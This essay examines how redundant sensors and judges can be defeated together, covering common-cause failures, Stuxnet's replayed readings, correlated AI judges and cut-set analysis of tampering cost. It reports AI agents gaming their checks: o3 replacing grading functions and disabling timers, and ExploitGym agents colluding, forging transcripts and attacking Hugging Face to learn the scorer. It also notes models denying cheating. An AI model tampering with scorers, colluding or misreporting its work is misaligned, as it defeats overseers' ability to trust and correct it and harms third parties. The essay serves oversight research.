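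In the tank, one protected gauge is enough to limit tampering, even though the other two outnumber it, because the overseer knows which gauge to believe. The test has to allow for noise, so a little tampering can still go undetected. If all three gauges read exactly 10.0 and the alarm threshold is 5.99, someone could raise the two unprotected gauges by about 0.3 each without setting off the alarm, which would move the estimate by 0.2. If no gauge were protected, they could move the estimate by any amount. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that an attacker who can produce a consistent falsification can cause an error of any size, while one who can't is limited by the mismatch that the test allows.

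Protecting a basic set means protecting as many sensors as there are unknowns, which can be several hundred in a large grid. In *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, Bi and Zhang (2013) therefore consider operators who can defend only the most important facts. They prove that a set of protected meters defends a given fact if and only if the fact can be worked out from those meters alone. In the five-meter example, the operator can defend the flow from 2 to 4 only by protecting the meter that measures it. The operator can defend the flow from 1 to 3 by protecting either its own meter or a pair made up of the meter for the power entering at junction 1 and one of the two meters on the line from 1 to 2.

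These theorems imply that if the protected sensors determine the fact in question, the overseer can rely on them alone, and the other sensors mainly improve precision. Otherwise, adding more unprotected sensors will not let the overseer determine the fact when someone can falsify all of them.

The theorems also assume a fixed relation between the state and the readings, so the attacker can change what an unprotected meter reports but not what a protected meter responds to. In the vault, a glass replica could fool a camera even if the camera, its cable and its screen were all guarded. To protect the fact the owner cares about, at least one protected sensor would have to respond differently to a diamond than to anything the AI could put in its place.

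## When channels err together

Channels can agree on a false outcome even when nobody has tampered with them. If a factory calibrates a batch of gauges against a faulty reference, they will all be wrong by the same amount, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or flaw makes several channels wrong at once. An overseer who assumes that channels fail independently will overestimate how much protection the channels give, even if no optimizer is looking for their errors.

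### The beta-factor model

The simplest model of common-cause failure comes from reliability engineering. Suppose each channel fails with probability Q, and a fraction β of those failures come from causes that disable every channel at once. The other failures are independent. The chance that all n channels fail is then approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Suppose each channel fails in 1% of cases (Q = 0.01). If the channels were fully independent, all three would fail together in one case in a million. If 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects all three (β = 5%), they fail together in about 5 cases in 10,000, which is 500 times as often. Nearly all of these failures come from the shared cause, because independent failures coincide in less than one case in a million.

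| Channels | All fail, per 10,000 cases, if independent | If 5% of failures are common | If 2.5% are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

With β at 5%, the second channel helps a great deal, the third cuts the remaining risk by only 15%, and further channels are almost useless. Two channels with a β of 2.5% are safer than ten with a β of 5%. So an overseer who already has two or three channels will usually gain more by making them less alike than by adding another.

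The model is crude because it assumes that each cause of failure disables either one channel or all of them. Analysts of nuclear power plants mostly use more detailed versions with separate parameters for causes that disable two channels, three channels and so on. The model also leaves out how the channels fail. Three broken gauges that show different levels still produce a mismatch, so an overseer who relies on comparison should worry most about causes that make the channels wrong in the same way.

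### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to make programs fail independently by having people write them separately. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several programmers or teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. Early users included the Swedish railways, which ran two versions of some signalling software and turned the lights red if the results differed.

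Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

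Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with an expected number below one. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

All the common faults in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared university does not explain this. Knight and Leveson also doubt that the specification was to blame. They attribute some of the faults to gaps in the programmers' mathematical knowledge. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. The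 mistake caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

However, a shared mistake does not always produce simultaneous failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when arithmetic has limited precision. This caused each of their programs to fail between 71 and 206 tests, but more than one failed the same test only eight times.

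Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem may simply be harder than others. This alone would make programs fail together more often than if their failures were independent. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's code fails on a particular input. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ, and the chance that two both fail is the average of θ². The average of θ² is larger than the square of the average of θ unless every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard enough to defeat half of all programs and the rest are trivial. A program then fails 0.5% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail in 25 cases per million. Instead, they both fail in 2,500 cases per million, a hundred times as many, even if the programmers never met and were trained differently.

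The experiment covered one application, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that they are useless. Some proponents of the method criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misdescribing it.

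The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the cost of writing many versions of a program was long a major obstacle, and that people have begun experimenting with the approach now that language models can write the versions cheaply. If one model writes every version, though, the versions all have the same author, unlike the students' programs.

### Two frozen sensors outvote a working one

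In physical systems, something as simple as water can be the common cause of errors in several sensors. An Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall, so the flight computers use the sensors to stop the pilots from exceeding a safe limit.

On 27 November 2008, a crew took off from Perpignan, France, to check the systems of a leased A320 that XL Airways Germany was about to return to its owner. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft with water. The maintenance manual required them to tape over the gaps around the sensors first, but according to the Flight Safety Foundation, they probably had not done so properly. Water got into at least two sensors and froze during the flight. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident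 investigation agency BEA, records that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and stayed in the same positions until the end of the flight.

Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reproduces the investigators' findings. The sensors froze within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the monitoring system gave the crew no warning. Later, at low altitude, the crew slowed the aircraft to check that the computers would prevent a stall. The frozen sensors still showed an angle typical of cruising flight, so the protection never activated. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were also too low, because the computers had calculated them from the same frozen readings.

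The investigators inferred that the third sensor was working because the stall warning sounded at about the right angle of attack, when the aircraft had slowed to 99 knots. But the sensor could only trigger a warning, because the protection was already inoperative. The crew lost control and all seven people on board died. The frozen sensors contributed to the accident, but so did the crew's decision to improvise the check at a dangerously low altitude and the automatic trim, which had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up.

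A similar incident six years later shows in more detail how computers can disregard the one sensor that is right. On 5 November 2014, two of the three sensors on an Airbus A321 froze at about 4.5 degrees as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, the German accident investigators, the computers average the three angles and reject any sensor whose reading is too far from the average. If sensors 1 and 2 both pass, the computers use only those two.

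If the true angle is 1 degree and the frozen sensors show 4.2 and 4.6, the average is about 3.3, and the accurate sensor is the furthest from it. In the A321, the computers rejected the third sensor because it differed too much from the other two. The frozen readings had already activated the stall protection, which pushed the nose down until the aircraft was losing 4,000 feet a minute. The pilots levelled off by pulling back hard on the controls, and they had to keep pulling. Switching off the unit connected to the third sensor changed nothing. Twenty-three minutes later, after technicians on the ground suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, the crew switched off the second unit. This disabled the protection, and they landed safely.

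This is the same mistake as the majority vote in the tank with two false gauges, except that nobody caused it deliberately. The manufacturer examined the A321's sensors with investigators present and found no contamination, damage or defect that could explain the blockage. Inspecting each channel on the ground may therefore miss a fault that several share in flight.

### Why unanimity can weaken evidence

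A common-cause failure also changes how confident an overseer should be when all the sensors agree. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a diamond is in the vault, and each sensor is right 90% of the time. If the sensors err independently, each reading that shows the diamond is there multiplies the odds of its being there by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Three such readings give odds of 729 to 1, and twenty give more than 10¹⁹ to 1.

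Now add a 1% chance that something makes every sensor read "good" regardless of the outcome. After n good readings and no bad ones, the odds that the diamond is there are

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ)

| Good readings, none bad | Odds if sensors err independently | Odds with a 1% chance of common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 67 to 1 |
| 5 | 59,049 to 1 | 59 to 1 |
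| 10 | over 3 billion to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| 20 | over 10¹⁹ to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 50 | over 10⁴⁷ to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

After the third reading, more agreement makes the overseer less confident that the diamond is there, because sensors with a 10% error rate should sometimes disagree. If the sensors are working and the diamond is there, all twenty will read "good" only 12% of the time, whereas a common failure produces that result every time, whether or not the diamond is there. Twenty good readings therefore raise the probability of a common failure from 1% to 14%.

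In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse several cases of this kind, including a police line-up. Using data from experiments with witnesses, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also suppose that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

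Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law. Ordinary capital cases went before 23 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free.

In the vault example, a common failure makes all the sensors read "good", so a single bad reading among the twenty would rule out that failure and raise the odds from 13 to 1 to more than 10¹⁷ to 1. Real failures seldom make every reading agree. In the line-up example, one witness in ten still chooses differently when the line-up is biased, so a dissent makes bias less likely without ruling it out.

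Confidence falls only because the sensors are noisy. If they were perfect apart from the common failure, the overseer would expect them to agree, and the odds would rise to 100 to 1 and stay there however many sensors were added. To raise the odds further, the overseer would have to reduce the 1% or add a sensor that the common failure cannot affect.

The result also depends on when common failures happen. Gunn and colleagues consider a clay pot that may have come from Britain or Italy, and a laboratory test that contamination can spoil. If 80% of contaminated pots are British, a very long run of positive tests leaves an 80% chance that the pot is British, because by then the pot is almost certainly contaminated. In the case of a vault, an optimizer has more reason to falsify the sensors when the diamond is gone. If the diamond is missing in 80% of the cases where every sensor is stuck on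 "good", a long enough run of good readings from noisy sensors should convince the overseer that the diamond is probably gone.

### Reward models and AI judges

Overseers of language models increasingly use other models as channels. A *reward model* learns from human judgments to score a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to get high scores. This training favors answers that exploit the reward model's errors, a problem known as *reward hacking*. One proposed remedy is an *ensemble*, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different errors.

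In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) optimized for reward models' scores in two ways. They trained language models to score higher, and they used reranking, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They found that optimizing for one reward model's score did not necessarily raise the score from another trained on the same data. This is encouraging because it means that some errors are specific to one model, so the others can help correct them.

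How much an ensemble helped depended on how early its members had diverged. A reward model learns first from a large amount of general text (*pretraining*) and then from human judgments (*fine-tuning*). Random numbers determined by a *seed* affect both stages. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds did better than single models. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Some forms survived because all the members made similar errors. If every member overrates long answers, for instance, the average, median and minimum of their scores will also be too high for those answers.

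Selecting answers by score makes a rare shared error much more important. Suppose that 5 answers in 10,000 fool every member of an ensemble and score higher than any honest answer. Someone who checks a few random answers will almost certainly miss the problem. But if the system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, the chance that at least one of them fools the whole ensemble is 39%, and with 10,000 answers it is 99%. Training against the scores also searches for such answers.

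Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources ensembles need or make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several approaches. One keeps a single large network and adds several small output layers, each of which gives its own score. Another trains a separate set of small adjustments to the network for each member (LoRA). In one comparison, this was more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. A third averages the internal parameters of models trained under different conditions, which makes the result more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. However, averaging produces a single model, so the overseer has no second score to compare.

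Using models from different companies as judges doesn't guarantee independence, because the models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models, using two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

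The correlation was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also substantially higher between models that were individually accurate. This makes it harder to choose a panel of judges, because the most accurate models are the obvious candidates but also have the most errors in common.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may choose them for good reasons. Some questions are also harder. The correlation between models' errors therefore need not come from shared training data or methods. Whatever its cause, an overseer who trusts a panel's agreement will be misled when the models make the same mistake.

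Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of four-option questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. If they are instead both wrong on 5% and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they agree on a false answer for 3% of the questions, about nine times as many. The overseer needs to know both how often the judges fail together and how often they then give the same wrong answer, because comparing their answers can expose a shared failure only when the answers differ.

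In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured similarity in a way that also accounts for correct answers and the probabilities models assign to each option. They had language models grade the answers of others. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded roughly 8,700 answers from each of 38 models with 135 million to 72 billion parameters. The judges tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, so if the trend has continued, today's strongest judges have even more errors in common.

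### Which differences help, and how to measure them

Identical copies of a sensor protect against a part that wears out at random, but not against a flaw in the design. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Having different people write each version protects against more, but as the 27 programs show, people who work separately can still find the same things difficult. According to Knight and Leveson, hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways in which several parts could fail together and changing the design to remove them.

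The best protection is often a channel that depends on different facts. The A320 at Perpignan had one. One of its computers estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel used from the takeoff weight. Ice in the sensors distorted the first estimate but could not affect the second. When the two figures diverged, a cockpit display showed a message telling the crew to check the weight. Comparing unlike channels had detected a problem that comparing similar sensors had missed, but according to Code7700, nobody noticed the message.

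The way people install and maintain the channels must also differ. The two frozen sensors had separate circuits and served different pilots' instruments, but the same rinse soaked both. A rule against doing the same work on every sensor before the same flight would have made two of them less likely to freeze together.

The evidence favours using AI judges that differ in pretraining, developer and base architecture, but the benefit is limited because accurate models share some errors. A check that doesn't rely on a model's opinion, such as running code, can catch some errors that all the judges miss. It may miss errors too, but they are less likely to be the same ones.

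To measure shared error, an overseer needs cases where they know the right answer from another source. Knight and Leveson criticised two earlier experiments for assuming that an output was correct whenever two versions agreed, since this assumption hides shared errors. With known answers, the overseer can count how often each channel fails and how often several fail together, then compare the joint failures with the number expected if the channels failed independently. In Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, joint failures were about ten times as frequent as independence would predict. Records of real breakdowns can be used in a similar way to estimate β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause.

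For very reliable systems, showing that channels rarely fail together takes more data than anyone can collect. Showing with 95% confidence that they do so less than once in a million cases takes about three million trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish that separately written versions fail independently at the reliability people demand of life-critical software. They also argue that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

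A million random trials can give a good estimate of how often channels will fail together in random use. That estimate may be far too low if an optimizer chooses the cases, or if someone deliberately interferes at a point that several channels share. A better test for these situations is to search for inputs that fool one channel and count how many of the others they also fool.

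## What it takes to control every channel

The frozen sensors at Perpignan failed together by accident, but an optimizer that gains from false readings can look for the points that several channels share. To judge how well redundancy protects against it, an overseer needs to know the easiest way to alter every channel and whether that is easier than doing the task.

### Access points and cut sets

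An *access point* is a place, such as a cable, a database or a display, from which someone can alter one or more channels. It doesn't have to be electronic. The pedestal in the diamond vault is an access point, because a good replica placed there falsifies the readings from the cameras and the scale.

Safety engineers use fault-tree analysis for a similar problem. They start from an accident, such as a reactor losing all its cooling, and work backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Each such combination is a *cut set*. A cut set is *minimal* if, without any one of its failures, the rest would not be enough to cause the accident. If two cooling pumps share one power supply, the minimal cut sets are the failure of both pumps and the failure of the power supply.

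For an overseer worried about tampering, the accident is complete falsification. A cut set is then a set of access points from which someone can alter every channel that would contradict the false outcome. If access point a costs c(a) to use and reaches the channels in the set S(a), the price of complete falsification is

price = min Σ c(a), over all sets of access points whose S(a) together include every such channel

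An optimizer can choose which cut set to attack, so the overseer should worry most about the easiest one to compromise, whereas an engineer worried about accidents has to consider how likely each one is to fail. The security index doesn't measure how hard a cut set is to compromise, because it only counts the readings someone must change. If a hundred readings that bear on the same fact all pass through one poorly guarded computer, falsifying all of them is easy.

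### Five sensors and a database

Suppose an AI needs 10 hours to falsify each of five sensors separately. All five send their readings to one database, which takes 20 hours to alter. Doing the task takes 25 hours. There are two minimal cut sets, the five sensors at 50 hours and the database at 20, so an AI that minimizes effort will alter the database rather than do the task.

| Arrangement | Cheapest cut set | Price |
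|---|---|---|
| Five sensors, all on the database | The database | 20 |
| Six sensors, all on the database | The database | 20 |
| Five sensors, one off the database | The database and the separate sensor | 30 |
| Five sensors, two off the database | The database and both separate sensors | 40 |
| Two off the database, but one administrator account controls all five readings and costs 22 to take over | The account | 22 |
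| Two off the database, but the program that compares the readings costs 15 to alter | The program | 15 |

Adding a sixth sensor on the same database doesn't make falsifying every reading any harder. Moving one of the original five sensors to its own line raises the effort required to 30, which is more than honest work takes. Moving two raises it to 40 and leaves some margin in case the overseer has misjudged the effort involved.

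An overseer is likely to forget the access points in the last two rows. The calculated effort is only an upper limit, because a missing access point can make the true effort lower but never higher. The program that compares the readings deserves particular attention because someone who controls it can report agreement whatever the sensors show, without creating a consistent set of false readings.

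At the other extreme, if a sensor that nobody can alter or deceive settles the fact in question, no amount of effort is enough to falsify every measurement consistently. This is the theorem about protected sensors, restated in terms of effort.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware that analysts discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. One version took over the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. According to Ralph Langner, a control-systems engineer who analysed the code, this version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure build. The operators' screens showed a plant running normally, and the controller's protection program did not react because it received the same recording.

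The pressure sensors could all have been working perfectly. Their readings reached the operators through the controller, so the controller alone was a cut set. Adding more sensors to that controller, or more accurate ones, would only have made the recording shown to the operators more detailed. A single gauge with its own dial would have been more useful, provided someone read it.

Stuxnet's recording repeated exactly every 21 seconds, but the noise in real readings does not repeat that way. A very simple program could have detected the loop if someone had written it and run it on a machine that Stuxnet did not control.

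A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges. Langner pointed out that experienced staff in the hall could have heard the machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The broken centrifuges were evidence too, although this type broke often in normal use. Stuxnet left some channels untouched, but it only had to falsify the ones people used to decide whether the plant was safe.

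### Agents that share a computer with their tests

The attackers at Natanz needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way into its controllers, but an AI agent working in software may need neither. The tests, timers, logs and scores are often in the same environment as the agent's work, where it has permission to write files and run commands. NIST, the US standards agency, considers it especially hard to protect scoring from agents that can execute code.

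METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several examples involving o3, an OpenAI model that is old by late-2026 standards. In one, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code checked the program's output against a known correct answer and timed the program. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned that answer. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. Both measurements looked excellent, but o3 had falsified them through one access point, the process its program shared with the scorer.

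In another run, o3 redefined what it meant for two results to be equal, so the scorer's comparison always succeeded. In a third, it replaced the grading function with one that always reported a perfect score. More test cases would not have helped in the third run, because o3 had replaced the function that would have run them.

METR caught some of o3's cheating by picking out abnormally high scores and reading those runs by hand. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where this turned up cheating and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left unremarkable scores. On other tasks, an honest agent could also reach the maximum score, so METR had another model read the transcripts and report anything suspicious. This was easier because o3 usually described what it was doing.

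METR also tried both methods on the same runs by an earlier model. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, the model reading transcripts found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. If the methods missed cases independently, the estimate would be about six cases in all. The sample is tiny, though, and the true number would be higher if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cheating.

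*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems. A model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and tests hidden from the agents added very little.

o3 may have cheated more often when cheating was easier relative to doing the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks and in about 30% on a second. In the second collection, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass, and the tasks may also have been harder. METR mentions both explanations, along with a difference in the software around the model, but its data cannot separate the three.

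Asking o3 to use only methods the designer probably intended did not reduce its cheating on one task METR tested. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the results, in which o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% with that request. Each prompt was run 20 times, so the increase could easily be chance.

Making the shortcuts harder to use has worked better. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with realistic opportunities to cheat, such as tampering with functions used in the evaluation. Simple hardening of the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing task success. Those figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Closing the easiest access points can therefore be worthwhile even if a determined agent could find others.

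### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Within hours, they worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so any agent could produce the right flag without exploiting anything. According to METR, submitting such a flag would have been enough to pass.

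After reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, the agents concluded that a model would also read each transcript to check that the agent had obtained the flag through the intended flaw. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents spent days trying to falsify two channels when they only had to falsify one.

The agents tried three approaches. The first was to replace the target with a modified program that really had an exploitable flaw. An agent could then attack it in the intended way, and the transcript would accurately record an attack on the wrong program. The agents built such programs and put copies in the shared store, but METR never saw the store deliver one in place of the original.

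The second approach was to alter the transcripts. The agents developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contain false output as a result. But this worked only from the moment an agent set it up, and the setup was visible in the transcript. Many agents had already seen the flag they were supposed to discover later. They called themselves "poisoned" because they expected a scorer to notice that the flag appeared too early in the record. Some edited the logs they could reach, although they recognised the real record was elsewhere. METR found no sign that any agent had altered the real record by 13 July.

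The third approach was to tamper with the scorer, which required finding out how it worked. Some agents set up programs to send information back to the others after they submitted their answers. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn more about the scorer.

The worked example leaves out this kind of harm. It treats the difficulty of tampering as a reason to do the task honestly, but an agent may put in the extra effort to tamper anyway and harm other people in the process. Here, believing that a second channel existed was enough to keep agents working on ways to falsify it. This gives some support to Christiano and colleagues' worry about relying on ever more sensors to restrain an AI that would tamper if it could.

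Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July. Towards the end of that period, agents gained administrator access to the shared store, which METR believes would have made it easy to plant their modified targets there. OpenAI has said that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

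The agents also shared the work of finding a way to cheat. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours to discover a trick and 5 hours to use it, while honest work takes 25 hours per task. A single agent with one task saves time by working honestly. If agents can pass the trick on, cheating takes less total time once they have more than 50 tasks between them. At ExploitGym, agents volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, or pointed out to poisoned agents that they had no score to lose. An overseer who calculates how long cheating would take one agent on one task could therefore be badly wrong about a thousand agents that can communicate.

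Investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent, and the agents often stated their intentions in their reasoning. They were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. The false outputs METR noticed were also crude. In one transcript, a command should have printed the word "REAL" and then paused, but a different word appeared and the command finished at once. Either the wrong word or the missing pause would have been enough to expose the falsification.

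METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to read all this evidence. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse the transcripts. METR cannot rule out that it missed more sophisticated falsifications.

### How often agents cheat now

As of December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, shows large differences between models in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating occurred in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% by Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% by Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from the same tests of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates are averages over 25 scenarios, so they are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which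 also scored 4.1%, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

These rates include more than falsified measurements, because Gray Swan also counts an agent as cheating if it reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or if it crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The deletion did free up storage, so the measurement was accurate.

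Overseers cannot rely on agents to confess, because an agent's account of its own conduct is another channel it can falsify with almost no effort. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Is complete falsification too hard to sustain?

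A defender of redundancy can point out that the falsifier has to control every channel, because the overseer can detect the deception from a single accurate channel that contradicts the rest. That channel may be something nobody installed as a sensor, such as the sound of a centrifuge.

The falsifier must also hide the consequences of a false reading. Suppose the three tank gauges show a level of 14 when the true level is 10. If the operators then try to draw off 11, the tank will run dry even though the gauges indicate that 3 should remain. To avoid discovery, the falsifier must now deal with the pump, the customer waiting for the liquid and the accounts. Each may require a different access point. The poisoned agents had a related problem, because they could falsify future entries in a transcript but not the entry that already contradicted them.

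Small daily risks add up over long periods. If a falsifier has a 1% chance of making a mistake each day, it has less than a 3% chance of going a year without one. If the daily chance is 0.01%, its chance of going a year without a mistake is 96%. So having to keep up a falsification for a long time is a serious obstacle for a clumsy falsifier, but much less of one if the falsifier almost never makes mistakes.

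The difficulty of controlling every channel also depends on how long the deception has to last. The vault's owner may check on the diamond for years, but a coding agent that receives its score after two hours may only need to keep up the deception until then. An overseer can extend this period by delaying the reward, but that slows down training and doesn't help if the false result has already done its damage.

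Failed attempts are another source of evidence. Much of the cheating METR found in 2025 was in runs where the cheating had not worked, and some of the ExploitGym agents crashed their own machines or lost the ability to run commands while testing ways to falsify transcripts. But a careful AI may be able to make its failures reveal less. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI that commits in advance to an exact sequence of 50,000 actions and installs a device that will cut the AI's power if it deviates. A small error would then stop the attempt before any visible tampering. The overseer would still see an unexplained shutdown, which they should investigate.

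The main counterargument is that an AI only has to falsify the channels that somebody reads. Judging by the cost of reading the ExploitGym transcripts, most of the traces that make deception difficult in principle go unread in practice. A capable system could also look for sensors and tamper with every one it found. The Alignment Research Center points out that this makes it unclear what it means to ask what an extra sensor "would have shown", because the AI might have found and falsified that sensor too.

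### Building a substitute

Keeping many false readings consistent is much easier if they have a common cause. A falsifier who edits readings one by one must work out what each sensor should show and keep updating the readings as events change. A glass replica on the pedestal keeps them consistent without these edits. If the owner moves a camera, the picture changes as it should, and a camera installed next month will show the replica as well. Similarly, the ExploitGym agents tried to swap the target for an easier program, since everything they did to that program would have produced genuine records.

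The Alignment Research Center describes an extreme case in which the AI has secretly built many tiny machines that dismantle the objects in a room and replace them with fakes. The machines respond to whatever the overseer does. If someone breaks a fake egg, they make the sound of a cracking shell and quickly produce a yolk. If the machines were good enough, almost any experiment would turn out as it would with a real egg, so perhaps no sensor could reveal the deception.

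The Alignment Research Center offers the tiny machines only as a possibility and does not estimate how likely such a failure is. This possibility refutes the claim that enough sensors must always work, but it does not show that such tampering would ever take fewer resources than doing the task. With present technology, it would take an absurd amount.

Varied sensors help because each new kind restricts what the substitute can be. A scale rules out a photograph, and a hardness test rules out glass. If the owner keeps adding tests, the cheapest object that passes them all may eventually be a diamond. That would satisfy an owner who only wants a diamond, but it would still be a theft from one who wants the original, perhaps because it belonged to a grandmother. Tests of physical properties constrain a substitute only in the properties they measure.

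### Capability and the difficulty of the task

Greater capability does not necessarily favour tampering, because it can make honest work easier too. If a better AI needed 10 units of effort instead of 25 to do the task in the worked example, and 20 instead of 40 to falsify all five sensors, it should still do the task. Some of the strongest current models have low cheating rates on Gray Swan's tests, which is compatible with this, although their developers' training against cheating may explain more of the difference.

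People tend to give more capable systems harder tasks, and faking success at a harder task may take little extra effort. A bank statement showing a profit of $5 billion takes about as much work to forge as one showing $5 million.

The chance of success matters as well as the effort. Suppose the reward is worth 100 and, in the same units, honest work takes 25 of effort and a complete falsification takes 40. If falsification succeeds 95% of the time, it is worth 95 − 40 = 55 on average. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, it is worth 65 and is the better choice. If the task gets harder and honest work's chance of success falls below 80%, falsification becomes the better choice, even though the sensors haven't changed. If the task is impossible, honest work is worth −25, and falsification is worth trying whenever its chance of success is above 40%. A penalty for getting caught would favour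 honesty, but only to the extent that the overseer catches failed attempts.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains within reach. ExploitGym contained many tasks that nobody could complete as intended. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong cites the investigators' estimate that this was true of 30–40% of the target programs. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

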